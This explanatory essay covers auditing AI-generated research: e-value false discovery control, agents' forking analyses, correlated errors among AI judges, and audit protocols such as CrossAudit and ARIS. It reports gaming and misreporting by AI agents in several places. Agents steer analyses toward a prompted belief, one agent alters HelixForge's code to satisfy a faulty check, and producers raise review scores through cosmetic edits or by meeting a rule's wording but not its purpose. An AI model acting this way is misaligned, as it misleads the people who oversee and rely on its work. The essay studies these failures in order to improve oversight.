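*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) extends e-values from one hypothesis to many findings. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among those reported, so a limit of 10% means an average precision of at least 90%. For a limit of *α*, the standard procedure ranks *n* findings by e-value and keeps the top *k*, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*th highest e-value is at least *n*/(*kα*). With 20 candidate findings and a limit of 10%, a single finding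 needs an e-value of at least 200, but if ten qualify together, each needs only 20. The procedure suits an auditor with a long list because it remains valid when the tests depend on each other.

### Many analyses of the same data

Testing alternative specifications measures how much a result can change under different reasonable choices. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents analyse three data sets thousands of times. They used one to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The researchers fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, then varied the AI model and its instructions. The mildest instructions described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and the strongest encouraged the agent to search for an analysis that supported it.

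An AI auditor with access to the full transcripts accepted 3,303 of 4,946 runs. It rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest instructions and 23% of those with neutral ones. The results of accepted runs still differed, sometimes in the direction of the effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions, and removing the rejected runs only narrowed this gap.

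Agents can also reach opposite conclusions without being encouraged to look for them. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent a short statement of belief, for example about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and selected one to report. On immigration, the average difference between the two sides was 72% of that between human researchers with opposing views.

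The two sides had almost identical results in the first round. The difference between them grew as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew further when it chose the final model. The researchers then shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes. The two sides still reported opposing effects, with a difference of 0.008 compared with 0.020 on the real data. The 0.008 difference must have come from the agents' choices, because the shuffled data contained no effect.

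An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports across four topics. In a sample of 40, most of the human reviewers agreed that 31 were sound. The reviewers saw a summary of the reported analysis but not the 99 models the agent had discarded.

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. They call it the m-value:

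*m*(*t*₀) = 2 · min{Pr(*T* ≤ *t*₀), Pr(*T* ≥ *t*₀)}.

Here *t*₀ is the reported result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that pass review. If 2% of these analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. For the immigration question, the researchers built a reference set of 4,392 analyses for about $100. Of the results human teams reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, while 5% would be expected if the teams had chosen their analyses at random from the set.

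A small m-value shows that an analysis is unusual, but the analysis may still be correct. If nearly every agent split the kidney records at random, 0.91 would look typical and the correct 0.68 would have a very small m-value. The method can expose selective reporting, but not an assumption that almost all the analyses share.

Running many analyses doesn't guarantee that the auditor will recognise the choice that matters. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from the agents' analyses did not fit their fixed list of categories, and in one example an unlisted decision changed the conclusion. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results can vary between runs with identical instructions and settings, and recommends many runs with models from at least two providers. That study covered single attempts at writing code,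 in which the model could not see its errors and retry.

Bertran and colleagues also used repeated analysis to look for hidden constraints. They gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them fill in whatever it left open. The results clustered around the team's original estimate, so the undocumented choices mattered little. If the results had been widely scattered, the auditor would have known that the estimate depended on something the description left out.

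### Reimplementation and faults in the audit

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn et al., 2026), a field report OpenAI published in July, gives examples of independent reimplementation. It covers eight projects, mostly in the life sciences, in which coding agents repaired, sped up or rewrote scientific software. Two OpenAI employees coordinated the report, and the project teams supplied their own results, most of which have not been independently reproduced.

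The most reliable checks compared the new software with an outside reference. One team rewrote STAR, a program that matches RNA sequences to a genome, and found that the new version agreed with the original on more than 99.8% of 10,000 yeast sequences. Another team added new methods to a statistics package and got plausible overall results, but simulated data with known answers exposed defects. In a third project, many unusual cases appeared only when the team used real data at full scale. Agents were unreliable judges of whether they had finished.

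Agreement with an older program shows only that the new one behaves the same way. A faithful copy reproduces the original's mistakes and hidden assumptions. To test these, someone has to write the analysis from the scientific description without following the old code.

HelixForge inserts known mutations into real DNA sequencing data so that researchers can test whether other programs find them. An early audit check reported an imbalance between the two DNA strands. The check had caused the imbalance by using only part of the data, but the agent responded by changing HelixForge's code.

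An auditor can reduce this risk by trying each new check on one example known to be sound and one known to be faulty. The faulty example is just as important, because a broken check can also miss a real fault. If the patient numbers in the kidney data were wrong, grouping records by those numbers would leave the score close to 0.91, and the auditor would wrongly clear the study.

In its announcement of the report, OpenAI counts three projects that combined its agent, Codex, with Anthropic's Claude Code. The clearest case of mutual review is the work on MHCflurry, a model that predicts which protein fragments the immune system can detect. The two agents took turns as author and reviewer while moving the model to a new software library. The team had added Codex after Claude Code alone struggled with subtle numerical differences, and found that the agents caught different errors.

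The final version closely matched the old one on 315 test combinations. But some reviews led the agents to add unnecessary code, which introduced new bugs, and the team still had to question and check a great deal. There was no controlled comparison with a single agent. It is also uncertain whether all three projects count as paired work, because the team that rewrote STAR says it used Claude Code throughout.

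### Assumptions that need outside knowledge

Reruns can show that a choice matters without showing which option is right. In Miao and colleagues' immigration data, analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly found a negative effect on support for welfare, while those that used the number arriving were much more likely to find a positive one. The right measure depends on how immigration is supposed to change people's attitudes, so an auditor needs a theory of that process to choose between them.

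A language model may know the relevant theory or find it in the literature, as GiveWell's critics did with studies of syphilis. But Bertran and colleagues warn that agents may overlook field-specific considerations.

Other assumptions need new measurements. GiveWell's critics asked whether the malaria parasites in circulation differ from those that a vaccine targets. If no existing study covers the region, someone has to collect and analyse samples there. Huang and colleagues took their reference answers for gene hypotheses from a laboratory experiment that altered genes across the genome. Using only existing data, POPPER confirmed fewer than 60% of the relationships that the experiment had identified. Yu and colleagues' small-scale reversals need larger experiments, because a small experiment can't detect an advantage that appears only at full scale.

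The existing data cannot test two assumptions in the kidney example. The first is that the recorded diagnoses are correct, which every rerun assumes. If doctors missed the disease in some patients, even the corrected score of 0.68 measures agreement with incomplete records. Doctors would have to re-examine a sample of patients to check this. The second is that the model works at other hospitals. All the data come from one hospital, so testing this requires records from another. The audit report should list both assumptions as untested, next to the corrected score, and name the data needed to test them.

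## Blind spots that the auditor shares with the system it audits

Suppose the producer and the auditor of the kidney study run on the same model, which usually splits records at random. The producer splits the records this way, and the auditor reads the code and finds nothing unusual. This is a shared blind spot, a kind of error that the producer makes and the auditor tends to miss. A second auditor helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses, which depends on how similar the two auditors are as well as how good each one is.

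### The chance that two checks miss the same error

If two checks miss an error with probabilities *a* and *b*, the probability that both miss it is

P(both miss) = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. If the checks are independent, *r* is 0 and only *ab* remains. The table shows what happens when each check misses 20% of errors.

| Correlation *r* | Errors that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
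|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If the first check and the auditor each miss 20% of errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor catches only 40% of the errors that got past the first check. Together they miss 12% of all errors. An independent auditor that caught only 40% of all errors would do equally well. A designer can therefore reduce joint misses by choosing an auditor that catches more errors or one whose misses are less correlated with those of the first check.

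Two auditors can miss the same errors even if they share no training. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and both auditors always catch them, while the other half are subtle and each auditor independently misses 40% of those. Each auditor then misses 20% of all errors and both miss 8%, so the correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0.25. A measured correlation reflects the difficulty of the errors as well as the similarity of the auditors, and changing vendors can reduce only the part that comes from similarity.

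The formula also describes an average over many kinds of error, so two auditors may have a low correlation overall and still both miss every case of one kind.

### Sources of correlation and their remedies

Two checks can share a model, but they can also share instructions or a misleading description of the work.

| What the checks share | Why both miss the error | Remedy | What the remedy leaves |
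|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It has the same gaps each time | A different model | Gaps common to many models |
| The vendor | Its models have similar training | Another vendor | Public data that all vendors use |
| Training data | The literature contains the mistake | Scripted checks, a human expert, new data | Mistakes that the expert also learned |
| The prompt or rulebook | Neither check looks for the fault | Rules or a task from someone else | Faults that nobody has thought of |
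| The producer's summary | Both start from the producer's account | A fresh session with the original files | The model's own gaps |

Fixing one source of shared blind spots may not fix the others. If the same model reads the kidney code in a fresh session, it may still treat a random split as normal. An auditor from another vendor may also miss the problem if it reads only a summary with the phrase "tested on held-out data".

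Scripted checks have no training data, but they can still share the blind spots of whoever decides what they test. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Fable 5 wrote a completion checker in ordinary code, and the checker repeated the launch script's mistake every time it ran.

### Self-preference

Dong and Chen base their case for using another vendor mainly on self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text when judging. They cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, whose fine-tuning experiments suggested that models favour their own text because they can recognise it. Two later studies they cite suggest that the effect is smaller. One found that much of the apparent preference reflects real differences in quality, since the judge's own answer may be better. In the other, only about half of the previously significant cases remained significant in tests that hid the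 text's origin. Dong and Chen therefore describe using another vendor as a precaution and do not claim a measured reduction in harm.

Similar models can also benefit from this bias. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to exam questions. The judges had to decide from their own knowledge whether each answer was correct. The researchers measured the similarity of each pair separately, from multiple-choice versions of the questions, as

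*κ* = (*c*(observed) − *c*(expected)) / (1 − *c*(expected)),

where *c*(observed) is how often the two models agree and *c*(expected) is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. This adjustment is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

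A judge can inflate the scores of related models without recognising their style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' own answers as the answer key for marking other models. If the judge and the other model chose the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. Hiding which model wrote an answer would not help, because the inflation comes from shared mistakes.

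### How often different models err alike

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

They then looked for characteristics that predicted agreement. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5 points. On the second, sharing a company added 6.6 points and the same rise in accuracy only about 1.4. On both leaderboards, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

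The agreement rates describe which wrong answer two models give, so they are not values of *r*, which describes whether the models go wrong on the same questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured *r* directly for nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people.

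The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Kohli translated this into an effective number of independent judges,

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which gives 2.2 for the nine models. At this correlation, the number would stay below 2.6 however many models joined the panel. The figure describes how much information the votes contain, so it doesn't mean that two models could replace the nine.

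All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9% of the time. The reference answers were only majority views, so people may also disagree on some of these questions. But Kohli attributes less than a seventh of the panel's shortfall on this task to the difficulty of such questions.

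*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set with known preferences. They were right about 92% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If their errors had been independent, two of them would both have been wrong on about 0.7% of pairs. The measured rate was roughly 5%, or 7.7 times as high.

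Changing the prompt made little difference in either study. Kohli reworded the instructions and reversed the order of the labels, but the effective number of judges hardly changed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that smaller models with different prompt formats were as strongly correlated on RewardBench as those with the same format. But these prompts all asked the same question, so the results don't show what would happen if two auditors had different rulebooks and looked for different faults.

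None of these studies involved auditing. A judge choosing between two answers has no logs to read or code to run, whereas an auditor that can rerun an analysis might correct a mistake it would make from memory. The correlations therefore give reason to expect that auditors will miss some of the same errors as the research systems they audit, but they do not show how often this happens.

### Same-model and cross-model review

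*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on a task closer to auditing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces of work in Korean, split equally among Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each piece, 150 in total. The reviewers were Claude in the original conversation, Claude in a fresh session, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. Each setup reviewed all 30 pieces three times.

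No single review was very good. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 (32%), followed by Claude in a fresh session (29%), Claude in the original conversation (27%) and the smaller Gemini model (24%). These differences could be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 22%, significantly lower than a review in a fresh session.

The two leading reviewers found partly different errors. In the first round, Claude in a fresh session found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Both missed the same 65 errors, while independent reviewers with the same recall would have had about 54 misses in common. The correlation between the two reviewers' misses was 0.31.

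| Two reviews | Planted errors that at least one review found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52%) |

The last row leaves out one piece of work because a review failed. On the remaining 145 errors, the mixed pair found 82.

The mixed pair clearly did better than two Claude reviews. But GPT-5.4 was also the stronger reviewer in this round, and the mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 10. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite Song as evidence that a reviewer's capability matters as much as its independence. The experiment does not show this, because it could not separate the effects of capability and independence. To separate them, Song would have needed several models to produce the work and then review both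 their own and each other's.

The better choice of reviewer may also depend on the type of work. Claude had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on code (41% against 37%) but a much lower F1 on tutorials (25% against 42%). Cross-model review also created new false alarms. In 136 cases, a reviewer from another vendor appears to have wrongly claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist, perhaps because it was missing from that reviewer's training data. An auditor could avoid many of these mistakes by checking the documentation.

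Several weaknesses limit what the experiment can show. A script decided whether a review had found an error, and it could credit a review for the right line number even if the review described a different problem. The script also compared keywords with a Korean answer key, although 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews in the first round were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. However, Claude found only 37 and 29 errors in its other two rounds, so the first was unusually good. A partial check on another data set found no detectable advantage for mixed pairs.

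The evidence that a fresh session improves review is weak too. In the earlier paper *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song argued that the original conversation anchors a model's judgement and that a fresh session gives better reviews. After Song excluded one run of uncertain origin, the fresh session's advantage over a first review in the same conversation was 1.5 percentage points and no longer significant. The two arrangements also differed in whether the reviewer saw the original request. A fresh session is still a sensible default because it takes little extra effort, but the experiment doesn't show that it removes many blind spots.

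### Another vendor or the strongest auditor

Dong and Chen's protocol requires the auditor to come from a different vendor, although their implementation relies on the operator to declare the vendor truthfully. The rule prevents an auditor from judging its own model's work. Yang and colleagues recommend, but do not require, an auditor from a different model family. They argue that a reviewer with different habits will look for weaknesses that the producer didn't anticipate. Neither team has measured how much its rule reduces the errors that auditor and producer both miss.

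If another vendor's model makes more independent errors, pairs from different vendors should have lower correlations than pairs from the same one.

| Test | Same vendor | Different vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relation between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety preferences | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Only Kohli's result points in the expected direction, and it is based on only two same-vendor pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's study all came from different vendors. Kohli found a larger advantage for different vendors on RewardBench, about 0.11, but Hossain and colleagues found none on that benchmark with newer models. Their same-vendor pairs were all Gemini models, so their result may not apply to other companies' models.

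These comparisons are between different models from one vendor, so they don't test an auditor that runs on the same model as the producer, where the argument for changing the auditor's model is strongest. In Song's experiment, two reviews by the same model shared more of their findings than reviews by different models did. The evidence therefore supports using a different model more clearly than requiring a different vendor.

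The case for using the strongest auditor instead of a panel comes mainly from voting experiments. In Kohli's study, the best model scored 84% on a second set of questions, while the panel's majority vote scored 78%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the best one scored 90.5% and the majority vote 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the paper recommends better individual models or better access to sources instead of a vote.

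An audit, however, can check each finding instead of taking a vote. If one auditor finds a leak and four others don't, someone can open the code and see whether the leak is there. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the legal questions. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but a majority vote discards any right answer that is outvoted, while an audit that investigates each finding could keep the good ones. The voting results therefore understate what a second auditor can add if there is time to check its findings.

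Hossain and colleagues' figures show how the trade-off might work. Their smaller open models were wrong on 34% of RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. If a leading model is wrong on 8% of pairs, the formula gives these approximate results:

| Second judge | Both judges wrong | The judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 5% | 6% |
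| A smaller open model | 4% | 35% |

The weaker judge leaves slightly fewer joint errors, but more than five times as many disagreements for someone to settle. If a vote decided the answer, adding weaker models to the leading ones could even reduce accuracy. A vote among the three leading models was right on 93.3% of the pairs, compared with 91.5% for a vote among all 11 models in the study. The larger mixed group did better on the safety preferences, where the leading models had little advantage.

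A strong auditor on a different model is a reasonable first choice, since it avoids self-preference without giving up much recall. Testing is the better way to decide whether a second auditor should come from another vendor. The team can plant errors in the type of work it does, then count how many each candidate misses and how many both miss. Two high-ranking models may miss the same errors, so a public ranking is no substitute for this test. The team also needs to know which auditor's findings are correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues left that question open when their second judge passed twice as many papers as the first.

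### Errors that survive every model

Dong and Chen accept that a second vendor's model has limited value if the public literature is wrong, because both vendors' models will probably have learned the same mistake. For this reason, they run scripted checks first.

Some errors do survive large groups of models. In Song's experiment, a third reviewer, the larger Gemini model, found only two errors that Claude and GPT-5.4 had both missed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a test of more than 12,000. But agreement on a wrong answer doesn't prove that the models learned it from the literature. The paper found that some models agreed because the test was flawed. If several auditors reject the same reference answer, a person should check it before recording a shared blind spot.

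No study here traced a shared error to a mistake in the training data. The claim that no panel will catch such errors is plausible and fits the results, but hard questions and faulty answer keys would produce similar patterns.

A human expert may have knowledge that the models lack. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as four to six independent votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. This estimate is probably too high, because Kohli draws each answer at random from the pool of 100, which ignores any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. Experts in a field have often read the same textbooks, so when a convention is in doubt, it may be better to ask someone from a neighbouring field.

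In the kidney study, suppose that most published papers split records at random and that models from every vendor have learned to do the same. A scripted check could detect patients with records on both sides of the split, but only if someone thought to write it. A statistician used to repeated measurements might notice the problem without a script. If neither happened, the hospital could still run the model on patients who arrive the following year. The score would probably fall from 0.91 to about 0.68, which would give the auditor a reason to look for the cause.

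## What happens after a finding

After an auditor reports a finding, the producer may correct the work, or a person may show that the auditor was wrong. Either way, someone has to check the outcome, and the process needs a rule for when to stop.

### One finding, step by step

In the invented kidney study, the model's score fell from 0.91 to 0.68 once the auditor kept each patient's records together. CrossAudit, the protocol that Dong and Chen published in August 2026, could handle this finding as follows:

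1. The auditor reports that the same patients appear in the training and test data. It cites the rule against this, names the files and marks the finding as blocking.
2. The producer regroups the records, retrains the model and saves a new version of the work with the score of 0.68.
3. The auditor examines the new version. If the abstract still claims 0.91, it blocks the work again.
4. Once no blocking finding remains, the system admits the work and the producer can submit the next piece.

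The person in charge can dispute a finding if the auditor is wrong, for example because it matched records by bed number and mistook different patients for the same person. The producer may also be unable to fix a fault, perhaps because the hospital has lost the numbers that link records to patients. After three rounds the case goes to a person, a step Dong and Chen call escalation. That person could ask the hospital for better data or drop the claim.

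### CrossAudit's rules

CrossAudit keeps the research in one repository (a folder that stores every saved version of its files) and the rulebook and audit reports in another. Work arrives in increments, such as one experiment with its results. Scripts check each increment first, and then the auditor reads it. The auditor is a model from a different vendor than the producer's.

Each rule has an identifier, a severity, a list of the files it covers, a reason, and a criterion that a competent reader can apply without further judgement. "No patient number may appear in both the training and the test file" qualifies, unlike "The evaluation must be fair", and is precise enough for a script to check. Dong and Chen prefer to turn such rules into scripts.

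Each finding has one of two severities, blocking or advisory. A blocking finding reports an objective defect, such as a contradiction between files or a result with no recorded source. An advisory finding concerns a matter of judgement, such as style or the choice of a parameter, and waits for a person to read it. Neither kind interrupts a calculation that is already running.

| Rule | Failure it should prevent | What can still go wrong |
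|---|---|---|
| Separate repositories | One agent changes the other's record | An agent rewrites its own record, unless the operator has locked the history |
| A person writes the rulebook, and the auditor must cite it to block work | The auditor imposes its taste, or an agent relaxes the standard | The producer meets the wording of a rule but not its purpose |
| No model can overrule a failed script | A model excuses an error that a script has caught | Nobody has written a script for the error |
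| Two severities | The agents bargain over how serious a fault is | A serious fault that no rule covers remains advisory |
| Three rounds by default | Two agents correct each other indefinitely | Many cases end up with a person |
| No admission without a valid audit | A missing, empty or outdated audit counts as approval | The operator never connects the verdict to the system that accepts new work |

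Admission depends on a receipt that comes with every verdict and identifies the exact versions of the work, the rulebook, the scripts and the auditor's instructions. If the producer changes a file after the work passes the audit, the receipt no longer matches and the system refuses the work. An audit report that cites no rule, or cites a version of the rulebook that the system can't verify, goes to a person. This happens even if a script has already blocked the work, because a broken audit shouldn't be mistaken for an ordinary scientific objection.

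An audit of Dong and Chen's own code found that the running system didn't use the program they had written to verify receipts. They fixed this, but each operator still has to configure the repository to reject work that fails an audit. Otherwise, the system gives a verdict but doesn't block the work. Dong and Chen consider this worse than giving no verdict because it creates false confidence.

The restriction on blocking also means that an auditor that notices the repeated patients in the kidney study can't block the paper if nobody has written a rule about them. It can leave an advisory note, or refer the question to a person if the answer requires evidence from outside the files. Dong and Chen suggest making a stricter rule advisory at first, so that the person can see how often it would have stopped work before making it binding. Rules can change only between audit cycles, because otherwise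 the requirements could change while the producer was revising to meet them.

### Disputes

A false alarm can damage sound work if the producer acts on it. In the bed-number example, the producer might discard a valid result or regroup the data in a way that makes no medical sense.

CrossAudit allows the person in charge to dispute a finding and give reasons. The auditor reviews the finding once more, then either withdraws it and records why, or upholds it. If the auditor upholds it and no rounds remain, the person in charge decides. Anyone who objects to the rule behind a finding has to propose a change to the rulebook.

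The producer isn't allowed to dispute findings, because Dong and Chen worry that its arguments would sway the auditor. As a result, the protocol doesn't fully handle false alarms. Even if the producer could immediately identify the column as bed numbers, it has to comply or use up its rounds. The system interrupts the person only for escalations, so unless they happen to be reading the reports, they may learn of a false alarm after the producer has already acted on it.

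### ARIS's score-driven loop

In each round of ARIS's review loop, the reviewer scores the work out of 10 and lists what needs to change, and the producer then revises the text or runs more experiments. According to Yang and colleagues, the loop ends after four rounds, or earlier if the score reaches a threshold (6 by default) and the producer has resolved all critical items. *auto-review-loop skill (ARIS)*, a September 2026 copy of the loop's instructions from the project's GitHub account, wanshuiyin, also requires the reviewer to call the work "ready" or "almost" ready before the loop can end early.

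| | CrossAudit | ARIS review loop |
|---|---|---|
| Work passes when | No blocking finding remains and the receipt is valid | The score is high enough and no critical item remains |
| Default limit | Three rounds | Four rounds |
| If problems remain at the limit | A person decides what to do | The loop ends, and a person decides whether to submit the paper |
| Who can contest a finding | The person in charge | The producer, in the stricter review settings |

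The producer has to try at least two remedies before it marks a criticism as unresolved, and a third model can then offer a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues also have the loop skip any experiment that would take more than four GPU-hours and flag it for a person. If either a new experiment or a change of framing could answer a criticism, the loop chooses whichever uses fewer resources.

Reframing the claim is often the honest response. If the kidney model works only on patients in its training data, the paper should say so. But a preference for the easier fix also favours edits to the text, which take almost no work, over experiments that could show whether the claim is true.

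### Why a better score may not mean better science

A score combines the quality of the evidence and the presentation, and a producer that revises to raise it will tend to make the easiest changes. Yang and colleagues list the main changes in the overnight run that raised a paper's score from 5 to 7.5. Softening the claims and correcting a mismatch between the model and its assumptions together added 1.5 points. A test on synthetic data and a clearer account of the limitations added 0.3. The last round, mainly a formatting pass, added 0.5. These scores come from a single run, so small differences may be noise, but formatting can't have made the results more reliable.

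*HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern over 12 runs of an economics pipeline whose reviewer can ask for more analysis as well as better writing. By the final draft, clarity had risen by 2.1 points out of 10 (from 4.3 to 6.4), the credibility of the causal analysis by 1.4, and novelty by only 0.3. The overall score rose by 1.5, although the five separate ratings rose by only about 1.0 on average. The improvement in the causal analysis may well be real, since the reviewer asked for further robustness checks in 10 of the 12 runs. But the same model wrote and scored the papers, which Zhu and Wang acknowledge makes the evaluation partly circular.

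Some revision loops can improve only a paper's presentation. *APRES* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a paper under instructions not to change its experimental results, then continues from the highest-scoring version. This is a reasonable way to make a paper clearer, but a higher final score is not new evidence about the results.

Repeated review can also eventually get a paper accepted. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers assessed papers that had been revised in response to earlier AI reviews. The average score rose by 0.30 points for AI-written papers and 0.36 for human-written ones. After two rounds of revision, the reviewers had accepted every AI-written paper. Some of this rise would probably have happened without revision, because a paper that received an unusually low score is likely to score higher when reviewed again.

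The best evidence that revision improves more than the writing comes from *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent worked on 30 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Of these, 25 had been rejected and 5 narrowly accepted. The agent revised the code, ran experiments and rewrote each paper over five rounds, guided by reviews. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, weak evidence or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty.

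The reviewer that guided the revisions raised its average score from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best version of each. The average from a separate AI reviewer from Stanford, whose comments the agent never saw, rose by only 0.65 points, compared with 1.16 for the first reviewer. The two reviewers use their scales differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much of the gain was illusory. Picking the best of several versions inflates both figures if scores vary by chance.

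Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers genuinely improved. The outside scores support this, but the guiding reviewer read only the manuscripts, so it couldn't check whether new experiments had been run as described. An agent that revised without reviews improved less, but this comparison is even weaker evidence because only the guiding reviewer scored that agent's papers.

### How designers try to keep the score honest

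One precaution is to start every review in a new conversation. Yang and colleagues made this a strict rule after the same reviewer raised its score from 3 to 8 over one long conversation. They attribute the increase to the story that had built up during the exchange. The paper may also have improved, and without a fresh review of each version it is hard to know how much of the increase was deserved.

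The September instructions don't follow this rule consistently. wanshuiyin has the usual Codex reviewer continue the same conversation from round to round, while reviewers on another platform start afresh but receive a file of earlier concerns. A reviewer with no memory can't check whether the producer fixed what an earlier reviewer found, but a list of open findings, without the earlier conversation, gives the next reviewer most of what it needs.

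ARIS also tells the producer not to hide weaknesses and to make its fixes before asking for another review. These instructions work only if the producer follows them, so the separate audits of code and claims matter more. Yang and colleagues warn that too many revisions can make a paper worse and that the loop may fit the paper to one reviewer's preferences. On the project's page, they describe the scores as "signals, not ground truth".

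CrossAudit avoids the problem of a single score by requiring the producer to satisfy specific rules. But a producer can also learn to follow a rule's wording without meeting its purpose. Dong and Chen expect the person in charge to notice when that happens and improve the rulebook. The shortfall is easier to see with a precise rule than with an overall score of 7.

### CrossAudit in computational chemistry

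Dong and Chen tested a close variant of CrossAudit in Dong's research, which screens additives for perovskites, a class of crystalline materials. A Claude-based agent plans calculations and launches them on remote computers. A Codex auditor, running on OpenAI models, reads each increment and writes a report. Where possible, a finding comes with a command that lets a person reproduce it in seconds.

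The first audit took less than six minutes and found that the digital fingerprints of some files didn't match the project's list and that some saved versions had a defective history. The system stopped the agent from submitting new production calculations or publishing claims until it had corrected the record. Over the first seven audits, the number of findings fell from 7 to 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, partly because the early audits covered a backlog of work and the later ones covered only new work.

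The system kept running, and the number of findings settled at roughly one to three per audit. By 3 August 2026, the record showed the following:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Audit cycles | 21 |
| Distinct findings | 23, or 39 counting repeats |
| Closed | 20, with 3 still open |
| Cycles from first report to closure | Median 1, mean 2.1, maximum 7 |
| Duration of an audit | Median 6 minutes, range 3.7 to 18.2 |
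| Time from one audit to the next | Median 34 minutes |

A finding counted as closed when the agent saved a change that named it and a later audit confirmed the fix. Closed findings are useful evidence that the loop acts on what the auditor reports, but they aren't independent proof that the reported errors were real. If the auditor raised a false alarm and the agent acted on it, the record would still show a closed finding. The record also can't show which errors the auditor missed.

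Ten of the 23 findings came up in more than one cycle, and 25 of the 39 reports cited the same rule. These repeats suggest that some fixes didn't address the cause. Dong and Chen propose using such patterns to decide where to add the next scripted check. It would also be worth changing how the producer works so that the fault stops recurring.

The trial had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the errors the researchers would have caught without the system. The auditor's model also changed during the trial, and the records contain four model names. The variant used four severity levels instead of two and could block publication and new calculations separately. The trial therefore shows that a loop of this kind can run in a real project, but not how well CrossAudit's exact rules work or whether they improve the research.

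### Where people belong, and what their attention costs

CrossAudit involves people only in writing rules, settling disputes and deciding cases that the agents can't resolve. The chemistry project also requires a person to approve every launch of production calculations. Dong and Chen hope people's workload will grow with the number of escalations rather than the number of increments.

Whether this saves time depends on how often increments escalate. If a person needs 10 minutes to check an increment and 30 minutes to settle an escalation, the system saves time only when fewer than one in three increments escalates. Time spent writing rules and reading advisory notes would lower that limit. An auditor that blocks nearly everything, as one did in Dong and Chen's planted-error trial, would leave people with more work than before.

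The chemistry project recorded how long its audits took, but not how much time people spent on repairs, approvals or the rulebook. The median of six minutes therefore covers only the audits, which are the quickest part of the process, and the hoped-for saving in human attention remains untested.

In Zhu and Wang's pipeline, a researcher chooses the question at the start and decides at the end whether the paper is fit to publish. A run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs about a dollar. If a careful check of the paper and its files takes two hours, one pipeline can produce papers about five times as fast as one person can check them. Either papers will pile up waiting for a decision, or the researcher will decide after a quick read of the manuscript, which is a poor way to find errors in the underlying work.

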